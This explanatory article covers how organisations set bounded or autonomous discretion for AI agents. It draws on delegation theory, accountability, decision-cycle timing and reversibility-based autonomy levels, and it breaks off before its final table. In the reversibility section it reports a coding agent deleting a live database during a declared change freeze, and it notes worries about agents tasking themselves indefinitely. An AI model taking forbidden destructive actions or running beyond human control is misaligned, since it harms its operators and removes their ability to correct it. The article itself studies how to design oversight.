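# Bounded and autonomous discretion in organisations when AI speeds up decisions

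## Discretion, accountability and speed in organisations

Discretion is the freedom a person or system has to choose what to do without asking first. A shop manager who may refund a customer and a ship's captain who may change course to avoid a storm both have it. Organisations give people and systems discretion because asking takes time, and they limit it because somebody has to answer for the result.

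Artificial intelligence upsets that bargain by speeding up actions without speeding up human review. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as sending a payment or changing a live system, and it can often plan and finish in seconds a job that would take a clerk half an hour. If a person must approve each action, approval soon becomes the slowest step, and the organisation comes under pressure to drop it. According to *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an article from INFORMS, the professional association for operations research, firms are already deploying agents that can take consequential actions with little or no human review.

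### Why organisations delegate, and what they lose

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason for letting people decide for themselves. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against central planning of whole economies, but the argument carries over to firms. A lot of useful knowledge concerns one place at one moment: a machine standing idle, a steamer about to sail half empty. Nobody can send it to head office as a statistic, because adding up the empty space on all the steamers throws away which ship, which port and which day. So the decision has to go to the "man on the spot", who can use the knowledge while it is still worth something. (Hayek adds at once that local facts are not enough for him either, and that he needs some news of the wider system.)

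Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, built a theory of the firm on the choice between moving knowledge to the person who decides and moving the decision to the person who knows. Moving knowledge is slow because someone has to absorb it, and the whole opportunity can be lost in the meantime. It also means telling the boss everything that might matter, because nobody knows beforehand which fact would prevent a bad decision, even though afterwards it often looks as if one easily shared fact would have been enough.

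Attention is scarce too. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. He concluded that a computer or a new department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out, a rule reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). An AI agent that sends its manager two hundred proposals a day may well fail that test, even if the proposals are good.

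But delegation also creates what Jensen and Meckling call agency costs. The people given a decision have their own aims, so the firm pays for controls and bears any losses the controls fail to prevent. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive and the person who decides, *I*(*d*) the cost of poor information and *A*(*d*) the cost of conflicting aims. The firm wants to minimise *I*(*d*) + *A*(*d*). As the decision moves down from the top, *I* falls and *A* rises. The best level is where one more step down would save exactly as much on information as it adds in conflict, or −*I*′(*d*) = *A*′(*d*). Neither cost is zero at that point, so even a firm that delegates perfectly makes some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of conflicting aims.

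Jensen and Meckling thought better technology could move decisions either up or down an organisation. Headquarters at Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to monitor its shops and direct them almost hour by hour. The retailer J. C. Penney used closed-circuit television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose stock for local tastes.

The theory needs one change before it applies to AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the theory's vocabulary of delegation but drops the assumption that the agent has interests which pay and penalties can align. The worry with software is that its dispositions differ from what its principal (the person it acts for) intended, or drift away from it over time, and bonuses cannot correct that. Human subordinates also learn what the boss cares about from training and conversation, and the boss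 can ask whether they understand why something matters. An AI agent offers no reliable equivalent, so on this account the principal has to specify far more in advance.

### Bounded and autonomous discretion

Lawyers have long distinguished limited from unlimited discretion. ICLR, a publisher of English law reports, defines discretion as freedom to decide within a range of options that may or may not have defined limits, and calls the unlimited kind "absolute discretion". Even a decision-maker with absolute discretion, who does not have to ask beforehand, may still have to give reasons afterwards.

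*Bounded discretion* is freedom to act within limits that someone else set beforehand. Whoever holds it must stop or ask on reaching a limit, and must account for their actions afterwards. The limits are usually set out in a mandate, a document that states what a person or system may do, up to what amount, and when it must ask. Asking is called escalation, and it passes the decision to someone with more authority. *Autonomous discretion* is freedom to choose the means, and some of the limits, without prior bounds or approval.

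Bounded and autonomous discretion are two ends of a scale, and most arrangements lie between them. A buyer with a fixed budget and a free choice of suppliers has some autonomy, and one who may also raise the budget when prices jump has more. Hardly anyone has full autonomy, since even an agent with no mandate is limited by the money in the bank account.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, the space that a surrounding belt of rules leaves open. Davis (2022), in *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, finds this misleading because it treats rules as the only constraint on a choice, when social pressure and people's idea of their own role also constrain it. Davis prefers to define discretion as reaching a reasoned decision. That seems right as a description of how people decide, but rules are the constraint that an organisation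 can write down and enforce, so Dworkin's comparison remains more useful for setting limits.

Much of the 2026 writing on AI agents uses the term "bounded autonomy", but not always with the same meaning. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, use it for business software in which a language model proposes actions and the software checks each one before it happens, with optional human approval for sensitive work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reserves it for machines that act without case-by-case approval, within limits fixed beforehand, while a person can still stop them. His five-level scale places approval of each action one level lower. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) uses "bounded delegation" instead, and requires that accountable people write the policy and that the agent never does. Anyone who finds these terms in a contract or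 product brochure should check whether a person still approves each action.

Neither bounded discretion nor bounded autonomy means "bounded rationality", which is Simon's term. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, Simon was describing the limits of information and computing power that any real decision-maker faces. Those limits come from the mind. The limits in a mandate come from a superior. (The two do meet: limited minds at the top are one reason to delegate in the first place.)

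### Authority and autonomy

Discretion requires some authority and some autonomy. Authority determines which decisions someone may take, and autonomy is how independently they take them in practice. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for AI in supply chains in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, but it also applies to people. A junior clerk who may spend at most $50, and whom nobody checks, has a lot of autonomy but very little authority. A treasurer who may move $50 million, but needs a colleague's signature on every transfer, has a lot of authority but very little autonomy.

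How often a software agent pauses for approval is a rough measure of its autonomy. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a highly autonomous agent decides and executes on its own, while one with low autonomy stops for approval at frequent checkpoints. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limiting what an agent can affect, which lowers the risk and may then justify fewer interruptions. How much autonomy firms allow depends partly on what they are willing to answer for, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its permitted levels of autonomy on that basis. It forecasts that most real applications will stay below the level at which people stop approving individual actions.

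Economists distinguish between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is actual control over decisions. An approver who signs whatever arrives has formal authority but very little real authority.

### Accountability and control

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and what he calls a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The actor owes the forum an explanation, the forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum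 can also reward, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still obtain redress.

On this definition, a complete log of everything an AI agent did is not enough for accountability. Somebody has to read the log, question someone about it, and be able to act on the answers. The agent is a poor candidate for the one who answers, because it can produce an explanation of sorts, but a reprimand or a fine means nothing to it. Ghanem also notes that current governance rules attach responsibility to a named person or company and do not let anyone pass it to a machine. The usual solution is an accountable owner, a named person who sets or accepts the limits and answers for what happens within them. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely", with no clear human owner to switch them off.

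Control is broader than accountability. Bovens places accountability after the fact, whereas control also includes orders, budgets and laws that steer conduct beforehand. Accountability can still influence conduct beforehand, because people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently.

An organisation can control actions before, during or after they happen. Before an action, it can write a mandate that covers a class of cases, or require a person's approval for each action (often called "human in the loop"). During the action, a person can supervise it and stop it if needed ("human on the loop"). Afterwards, the organisation can inspect what happened and correct the mandate for next time.

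Baum and colleagues argue that with AI agents, most of a principal's useful work comes before and after the agent acts. They imagine a secretary agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every reply, she is back to handling the correspondence herself, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she may miss the one message that broke a confidence. They recommend that she set out rules, values and triggers for escalation in advance, then inspect the results and revise. Management theory reached much the same conclusion long ago. They cite Peter Drucker's manager, who sets goals and constraints, does not interfere, and judges the performance at the end. Their argument is philosophical, with no experiment to support it, and depends heavily on the principal being able to foresee what will matter.

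### The decision cycle

A decision cycle is the time it takes to notice a problem, plan a response, approve it and act. A review afterwards informs the next cycle. Different people can handle different stages. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, similarly divided decisions into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. They argued that large organisations survive partly because the people who initiate and implement a decision are not the ones who ratify and monitor it. In a small firm, where one or two people know everything relevant, it can be more efficient to let them do all four.

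In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000. Previously, a clerk spent 30 minutes checking each invoice against the order and delivery note and preparing the payment. A manager approved it about four hours later, and sending the money took a minute, for a total of 271 minutes. The agent detects each invoice as it arrives, then does the clerk's work and sends the money in half a minute. If the manager still takes four hours to approve the payment, the whole process takes 240.5 minutes, about 11 per cent less than before, whereas without the approval it takes half a minute.

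AI shortens noticing, planning and acting. It can help with approving and reviewing by summarising cases or flagging odd ones, but a person still has to read and think, which does not get much faster. Ghanem expects organisations working at machine speed to treat an approval step as a bottleneck and remove it. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the wholesaler's agent now initiates and implements decisions. Without an approval step, ratification happens either in advance, when somebody signs the mandate, or not at all.

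Automatic limits take much less time than waiting for a person. Sohail and Haider tested their design in a working business application and found AI operation 13 to 18 times faster than manual operation, with or without the full set of safety layers. With the limits in place, the system finished 23 of 25 trial tasks and did nothing unsafe. It finished only 17 with safety layers switched off, because clear error messages from the checks had been helping the model correct itself. Twenty-five trials are few, and the designers ran them on their own system, but the result is evidence against the assumption that every limit slows an agent down.

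### One payment under three arrangements

Suppose the wholesaler receives an $8,000 invoice from a supplier it has used for years. The finance manager is the accountable owner in each column.

| | Approval | Bounded discretion | Autonomous discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm settles beforehand | Who may say yes | Pay up to $10,000, to suppliers on file, if the invoice matches the order and the delivery | A goal: keep suppliers content and cash in hand |
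| The $8,000 invoice | The agent prepares the payment and waits | The agent pays at once | The agent pays now, pays later or bargains for a discount |
| A $12,000 invoice | The agent waits, as with any other | The agent stops and asks | The agent pays if that serves the goal |
| What the manager must explain | Why she approved this payment | Why she set these limits, and whether the agent kept to them | Why she gave the agent a free hand |

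Suppose the $8,000 invoice carries new bank details, a familiar sign of fraud. Under approval, the manager may spot the change if she has time to check and does so. Under bounded discretion, the mandate in the table allows the payment because the supplier is on file and the paperwork matches, and nobody thought to add a check for changed bank details. Sohail and Haider saw a similar failure, in which two changes to the wrong record passed the application's own checks because the user had permission and the request was well formed. Under autonomous discretion, the decision depends entirely on the agent's judgement. The agent might catch the fraud more reliably than a tired manager would, but the firm has not decided what should happen when it doesn't.

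In every column, the auditor asks why $8,000 went to that account. Speed has cut the time for asking from four hours to nothing, but the manager is still accountable for the payment. At 300 invoices a day, she is accountable for 300 payments, and under the two faster arrangements she may have seen none of them before the money left.

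## Measuring where AI saves time and what the saving is worth

Timing only the wholesaler's clerk would have greatly overstated how much the AI agent would speed up payments, because most of the delay came from the manager's approval. An organisation therefore has to time every stage of the decision cycle, recording both when a case reaches each desk and when somebody starts work on it. A case that spends four hours with the manager might take her five minutes to read and spend the rest of the time waiting. A better summary shortens the reading, but the waiting depends on how many other cases have arrived and when she gets to them.

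### Timing the plan: the DASH experiments

Some of the clearest public timings cover only the planning stage. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers built AI planning tools and the Air Force compared them with military staff. After the first experiment, the Air Force reported that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

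The speed-up was much larger in DASH-2. Staff took about 16 minutes to draw up three courses of action, which are detailed plans for striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. AI tools drew up ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses these figures, which came from Major General Robert Claude, to calculate a 400-fold difference in plans produced per second. A commander's wait for a set of options fell by a factor of about 120, from 16 minutes to eight seconds.

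Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather. Subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. He blamed the schedule, which gave the developers only two weeks to build their tools.

The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, is more favourable. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people at matching the best available weapon to each target, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts could both be right, because software that is as accurate as people still makes many errors if people do.

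In DASH-3 they did. Six companies and one Air Force team brought tools to Las Vegas that autumn, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on a wider range of problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. As Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI system scored 97 per cent. The AI tools took less than a minute, which the Air Force describes as "up to 90% faster". (Less than one minute instead of 19 would be a cut of about 95 per cent, so the published figures don't quite fit together.)

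The gap between 97 and 48 per cent should be read with caution because it compares the best of several machines with the typical human result, and the Air Force had made the test hard for people on purpose. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of new material to absorb and an hour to work, and the organisers deliberately kept them under time pressure. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

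The time recorded for the winning software did not include its developers' preparation. They had reformatted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the written guidance into something the system could use. An organisation that wants the same result would need to count those hours too, or at least spread them over all the plans the system will make. The experiment also left weather largely to human organisers, who announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather had caused the one error that Claude described after DASH-2, so the higher score may partly reflect an easier test.

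DASH-3 is still good evidence that well-prepared software can outplan stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but it offers little evidence about experienced staff doing their usual work. Both experiments measured only the time taken to make a plan. The published results do not cover how long a commander took to approve one, how long execution would take, or how an opponent would respond. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "80% solutions", a good starting point that somebody still had to complete.

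### From a faster plan to a faster decision

Suppose a full decision cycle takes 60 minutes and planning takes 19 of them, as it did for the people in DASH-3. If planning makes up a share *p* of the cycle and AI cuts planning time by a fraction *r*, the whole cycle shrinks by *p* × *r*. A 90 per cent cut in planning time therefore shortens the cycle by 19/60 × 0.9, or 28.5 per cent, from 60 minutes to 42.9. Even a tool that planned instantly would leave 41 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. After the 90 per cent cut, a better planning tool could save at most another 1.9 minutes, so any larger saving has to come from the other stages.

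The calculation assumes that the other stages stay as they were. Approval often won't, because people who can plan faster tend to submit more plans. The simplest formula from queueing theory shows what happens then. If one reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases an hour arrive, the average case spends

W = 1/(μ − λ)

hours with the reviewer, counting both the wait and the review itself. Take a reviewer who needs five minutes per case on average and so can handle 12 an hour. At eight arrivals an hour, a case takes 1/(12 − 8) of an hour, or 15 minutes. At 11 arrivals it takes a full hour. The work has grown by 37.5 per cent and the delay has quadrupled, although the reviewer reads as fast as before. On average there are now 11 cases on the desk instead of two.

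The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others. If a new case arrived exactly every five and a half minutes and every review took five, no case would wait. Real cases come in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare time struggles to catch up after a busy spell. An AI agent that finishes work in batches would make the bunching worse. At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing.

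The table puts the two calculations together. It splits the hour into invented but plausible stages, with all times in minutes.

| Stage | People plan, 8 cases an hour | AI plans, 8 cases an hour | AI plans, 11 cases an hour | AI plans, 11 cases an hour, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Planning | 19 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Approval | 15 | 15 | 60 | 6.3 |
| Acting | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
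| Whole cycle | 60 | 42.9 | 87.9 | 34.2 |

In the third case, planning takes 17 minutes less, but the decision arrives 28 minutes later. The organisation now completes 11 cases an hour instead of eight, but if it bought the tool to respond faster, it has made things worse. Adding a second reviewer brings approval down to about six minutes, because one of the two is usually free. Cutting each review from five minutes to four would bring approval down from an hour to 15 minutes. This is cheaper than adding a reviewer, but reviewers miss more when they hurry.

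DASH-2 shows how far output can exceed what people can realistically review. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At 12 reviews an hour, one person would need more than 500 hours to read one company's output. If the software instead put forward only its best answer to each problem, the reviewer would finish in about an hour and 40 minutes. However, the software would have discarded about 299 of every 300 solutions, and the reviewer would not know whether any of those were better.

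### The backlog in science

Scientists have begun to report the same shift. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Experiments did not speed up to match, and about 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for about a quarter.

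Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among those who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. How long checking takes depends heavily on the field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system. Robots can take over some chemistry experiments but struggle with work on animals.

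These figures are self-reported estimates from people the researchers recruited through online panels, which may overrepresent keen AI users. Many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test can pick the best ones, provided it can tell which they are.

Records of behaviour give a partial check on the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request demanded more expertise. Chat records don't show any checking that scientists do at the bench or in their heads, so they probably re-examine answers more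 than a third of the time.

### Whether faster decisions are better

The value of shortening a cycle by 17 minutes depends largely on the decision window, the time within which an action is still of use. If a target will move out of range in 45 minutes, cutting the cycle from 60 minutes to 42.9 lets the staff act in time. If the target will be gone in 30 minutes, both cycles are too slow. If it will stay put for three hours, both are fast enough, and the staff could spend the 17 minutes checking the plan.

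The wholesaler's invoices mostly belong with the last of these. Suppose a supplier offers 2 per cent off an $8,000 bill for payment within ten days. The discount is worth $160, and a four-hour wait for approval does not put it at risk. AI saves the clerk's half-hour whether or not the manager has to approve the payment, so removing the approval step saves only the few minutes the manager spends on it. Firms that quote the full reduction in elapsed time as the benefit of autonomy often count hours when nobody was working and the delay did no harm.

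Advocates of speed usually make a broader claim, that quick firms do better in general because they learn sooner and reach opportunities first. The classic evidence is Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). Her team interviewed every top manager at eight microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when the industry was changing quickly, and reconstructed one or two major decisions at each firm. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, until the firm committed itself. Four firms took between six weeks and four months, and the other four took between six and 18 months.

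Eisenhardt found that fast teams used at least as much information as slow ones, and often more, although earlier researchers had argued that teams decide fast by cutting corners. The fast teams followed current figures on their own operations and competitors, while slow teams relied on forecasts and planning. The fast teams also compared several alternatives at once, and they consulted widely but gave most weight to one or two experienced colleagues. If the managers could not agree, the chief executive and the relevant department head decided. A slow team at one firm spent about a year deciding whether to change strategy before it seriously considered what the new strategy should be.

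After the study, sales rose by at least half at all four fast firms. One slow firm went bankrupt and another lost 30 per cent of its sales. Eisenhardt nevertheless calls the evidence on performance "tenuous", since many other things affect a firm's results, and she warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might turn out very differently. With only eight firms, the study cannot separate the effect of speed from that of good management. The closest it comes to a before-and-after comparison is a slow firm that replaced its chief executive. The new chief executive sped up decisions, sales rose 50 per cent and the firm became profitable, but he also changed other things.

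Two later studies gave some support to deciding quickly. Judge and Miller (1991) found that fast decisions went with better performance only in fast-changing environments. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data gathered from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 to fit a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships together. Fast decision-making predicted later growth and profit. Following firms over four years makes it less likely that the link arose because success gave managers the confidence to decide quickly, but it does not rule out a common cause, such as able managers who both decide quickly and run good firms.

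*The speed trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) reports a 19-month study of one Internet start-up. The study found that an organisation's past emphasis on speed can also create the need for speed, which researchers usually attribute to the market. For example, a hasty promise to a customer creates a deadline, which forces another hasty decision. The start-up made decisions faster and faster and eventually went bankrupt.

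One bankruptcy cannot show how common the trap is. But it makes the other studies harder to interpret, because managers who report a fast-changing environment may be describing pressure they created themselves. An organisation that adopts AI agents could easily create the same kind of pressure. If it starts answering customers in seconds, they will come to expect that speed, and the old four-hour approval will seem intolerable even though no customer had complained about it before.

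The results may be mixed because firms differ in how well they can recover from a bad decision. In *Deciding Fast*, Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020) surveyed two senior managers at each of 117 UK firms about one recent strategic decision. One manager rated how quickly the team had decided and the other rated how good the decision was, so no single manager's bias could affect both ratings. Taken alone, speed had almost no relationship with quality. In fast-changing markets, quicker decisions were better where there were plentiful resources and room to grow, but worse where resources were scarce. Shepherd and colleagues suggest that a firm with resources to spare can correct a mistake, while a struggling firm may not get another chance. How thoroughly the managers had gathered and analysed information predicted quality much better than how quickly they had decided.

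Shepherd's team surveyed each firm only once, so their results cannot establish cause either, and the managers rated quality themselves. All this research also concerns strategic choices that take weeks or months, so it is poor evidence for or against paying an invoice in half a minute. Eisenhardt's finding about method carries over best. AI can supply current information and several alternatives at once, which her fast teams had. But her teams also had experienced people who knew the business well enough to choose between the alternatives, and a planning tool does not provide such people.

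### When time is no longer the scarce resource

Army planners have tried AI in conditions closer to real staff work than those of the DASH experiments. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described a 2026 training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their plans officer talked through a complex defence at a map for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had produced a first draft of the brigade's order from the transcript, in the Army's required format. The staff also used AI to pull tasks and deadlines out of orders from above, and within an hour sent the battalions a complete warning order, which tells them what to prepare for. Another officer used AI to generate awkward questions about the plan.

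The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, leaving two-thirds of the planning time to subordinate units, as Army practice requires. The captains believe most brigades are much slower, but they had no comparison group. The captains also found errors in the AI's work, including wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the map lines that units use to coordinate their movement) and travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors before they did harm. The captains do not record how long the checking took, which another brigade would most need to know before copying them.

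The commander and his staff at Fort Polk did not let AI draw up courses of action, which is the task DASH-3 tested. Their choice can be reconciled with DASH-3 because the two situations differed. In DASH-3, the software received the commander's intent and the performance data, and was scored on whether its options were viable. At Fort Polk, the commander and his staff still had to decide which part of the fight mattered most and how much risk to accept, and a viable plan can get both wrong.

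Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no". AI makes it easy to produce a balanced plan in which every objective gets its share. But when objectives compete for the same resources, somebody has to decide which one loses, and more analysis cannot settle that because the answer is not in the data. Drafting a plan by hand used to make staffs dwell on such conflicts, which a polished plan produced in minutes can hide.

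Denzel's own command had several conflicting missions, including military readiness and managing the alliance with Japan. Language models kept producing tidy descriptions of its purpose, but each failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above the others. The planners eventually concluded that no single description would work and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. AI helped them get there by letting them try and discard many versions. Denzel is reporting on his own headquarters, where judgement was already scarce before AI. Still, his argument explains why a staff might get its plans much sooner without reaching a decision any earlier.

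At a US Army War College wargame in July 2025, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026, *AI Command and Staff*) watched a team use an AI-generated plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players worked from it for 30 minutes before they noticed, and even then one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." A measurement of how fast the AI wrote the plan would miss that lost half-hour. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the system ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken.

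Denzel recommends that staffs ask AI for several competing plans, work out where each one fails, and present those failures to the commander as the choices to be made. That work takes time, so he thinks commanders and staffs who can plan faster should slow down.

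## Deciding which actions may go ahead without approval

Denzel's advice to slow down suits a commander who faces a few large choices. A firm that makes thousands of small decisions a day can't slow them all down, so it has to work out which ones a person should review.

In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, its founder Jeff Bezos called consequential, nearly irreversible decisions "one-way doors" and said firms should make them slowly, with plenty of consultation. Most decisions are "two-way doors", which a firm can reverse if it dislikes the result. Bezos wanted individuals or small groups with good judgement to make these quickly. He worried that large companies use the slow process for almost everything and so experiment too little. He also thought that firms that rush through one-way doors fail before they get large, though he acknowledged some survivorship bias.

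A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he added that most decisions need only about 70 per cent of the information one would like. He also wanted firms to be good at noticing and correcting bad decisions. The split depends heavily on that skill, because a reversible mistake does lasting damage if nobody notices it.

Bezos's one-way doors are decisions that are both consequential and hard to reverse, but many decisions have only one of these properties. Nobody can recall a thank-you email to a customer, but it hardly matters. Shutting down a hospital's computers for an hour is easy to reverse but could kill someone. Amazon's 2024 letter, by Bezos's successor Andy Jassy, defines a two-way door as one that leads back with "few (if any) ramifications". This definition excludes the hospital shutdown, but it also requires people to judge a decision's consequences before they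 can classify it. Neither version covers urgent decisions, mistakes that are hard to spot, or outsiders who want to cause a mistake.

### What it takes to undo an action

Most of what AI agents do seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions that an agent takes through software. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified them. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work, so the irreversible share may well be higher in other fields.

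*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes that an AI agent's freedom to act should depend on whether the action can be undone. The agent may act freely if the action has no effect, and may act and then notify someone if the previous state can be restored exactly. Exact restoration requires that somebody has a full record of the previous state, that whoever acted can restore it without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message does not undo it, because people may have read it. If a further step can make up for the action at a known cost, as a refund sometimes can, the agent should ask first or draw on an approved budget. It should ask every time if recovery would be hard, and never act on its own if recovery is impossible.

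Undoing an action can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work, but when both had changed the same line, the software left the conflict unresolved. An action therefore tends to become harder to undo as other people build on it. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

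Reversibility also depends on preparation. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent could not restore the data, but a snapshot on the platform made recovery possible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. Money sent by wire transfer, for example, is no easier to recover when a manager has approved the payment.

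### Five criteria and five levels

Ghanem's framework, written for people who build, defend and test software, has five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone. He treats reversibility as the most important.

- *Consequence* is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- *Time-criticality* compares the decision window with the time a competent person needs for a review.
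- *Verifiability* is whether anything independent of the agent can check the action. Fixed rules and mathematical proofs do this best, and a second AI model helps only if it does not share the agent's blind spots.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker could shape the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the safeguards themselves.

The ratings determine the highest of five levels that an action may reach.

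| Level | What happens | Conditions for allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the machine | None |
| 1. Advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | Independent checks are weak, and either the consequences or the adversarial exposure are high |
| 2. Approval | The machine prepares the action and carries it out once a person says yes | The consequences are high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
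| 3. Bounded discretion | The machine acts within limits, while a person can stop it and audits a sample afterwards | The window is shorter than the review and the action is easy to undo or to check; or the action misses just one condition for level 4 |
| 4. Full autonomy | The machine acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all | Undoing is automatic and fast, consequences are low, independent checks are strong and adversarial exposure is low |

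Some decisions stay with people regardless of how those decisions are rated, including whether to change the requirements or limits, accept the remaining risk, replace or retrain a model, or disable a control. Even at level 4, people still set the machine's limits, so "full autonomy" here is narrower than autonomous discretion.

Ghanem also separates three human roles that people often group together as "oversight". An operator performs or approves individual actions, a supervisor monitors the stream of actions, and an accountable owner decides which actions may reach the upper levels. The owner remains answerable even at level 4, where nobody is monitoring.

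### When there is no time to ask

Time-criticality rests on a simple ratio:

decision window ÷ review time

If an action is useful for 45 minutes and a review takes five, the ratio is 9 and a person can approve it comfortably. If the action is useful for only two minutes, the ratio is 0.4 and the answer will come too late. (Ghanem calls time-criticality "high" when the ratio is *below* 1, which is easy to misread.)

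Below 1, approval is impossible, and the organisation must either use bounded discretion or not automate the action. It can use bounded discretion only if the action is easy to undo or check. If an urgent action falls outside the limits, Ghanem would not let the machine take it.

The review time should include any waiting. In the earlier queueing example, a five-minute review took an hour once 11 cases arrived every hour. For an action with a 45-minute window, that cuts the ratio from 9 to 0.75. An action that a person could approve in time when few cases are arriving can therefore miss its window on a busy afternoon.

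A firm can sometimes give people more time to decide by having the AI take a milder action first. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes placing a hold or blocking a card as partially reversible, and moving funds as irreversible. A bank's agent that suspects fraud could hold a payment at once and let a person decide whether to release or refuse it. The hold would still delay and annoy an innocent customer somewhat.

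A ratio above 1 makes approval possible but not always sensible. Ghanem favours more autonomy when there are so many requests that reviewers would rubber-stamp them.

### Sorting four actions

In practice, the sorting takes four steps:

1. Describe the action narrowly. "May the agent test our security?" is too broad, because Ghanem would allow bounded discretion for attacks on an isolated copy of a system but require approval for attacks on the live one.
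2. Rate the action on consequence, reversibility, verifiability and adversarial exposure, on the assumption that the agent might be wrong.
3. Compare the decision window with the time people actually wait for an answer.
4. Look up the highest permitted level, and have the accountable owner record it along with the ratings.

The table applies these steps to four actions. Only one, isolating a computer, is Ghanem's own example. The other three apply his framework outside software security, the field he designed it for.

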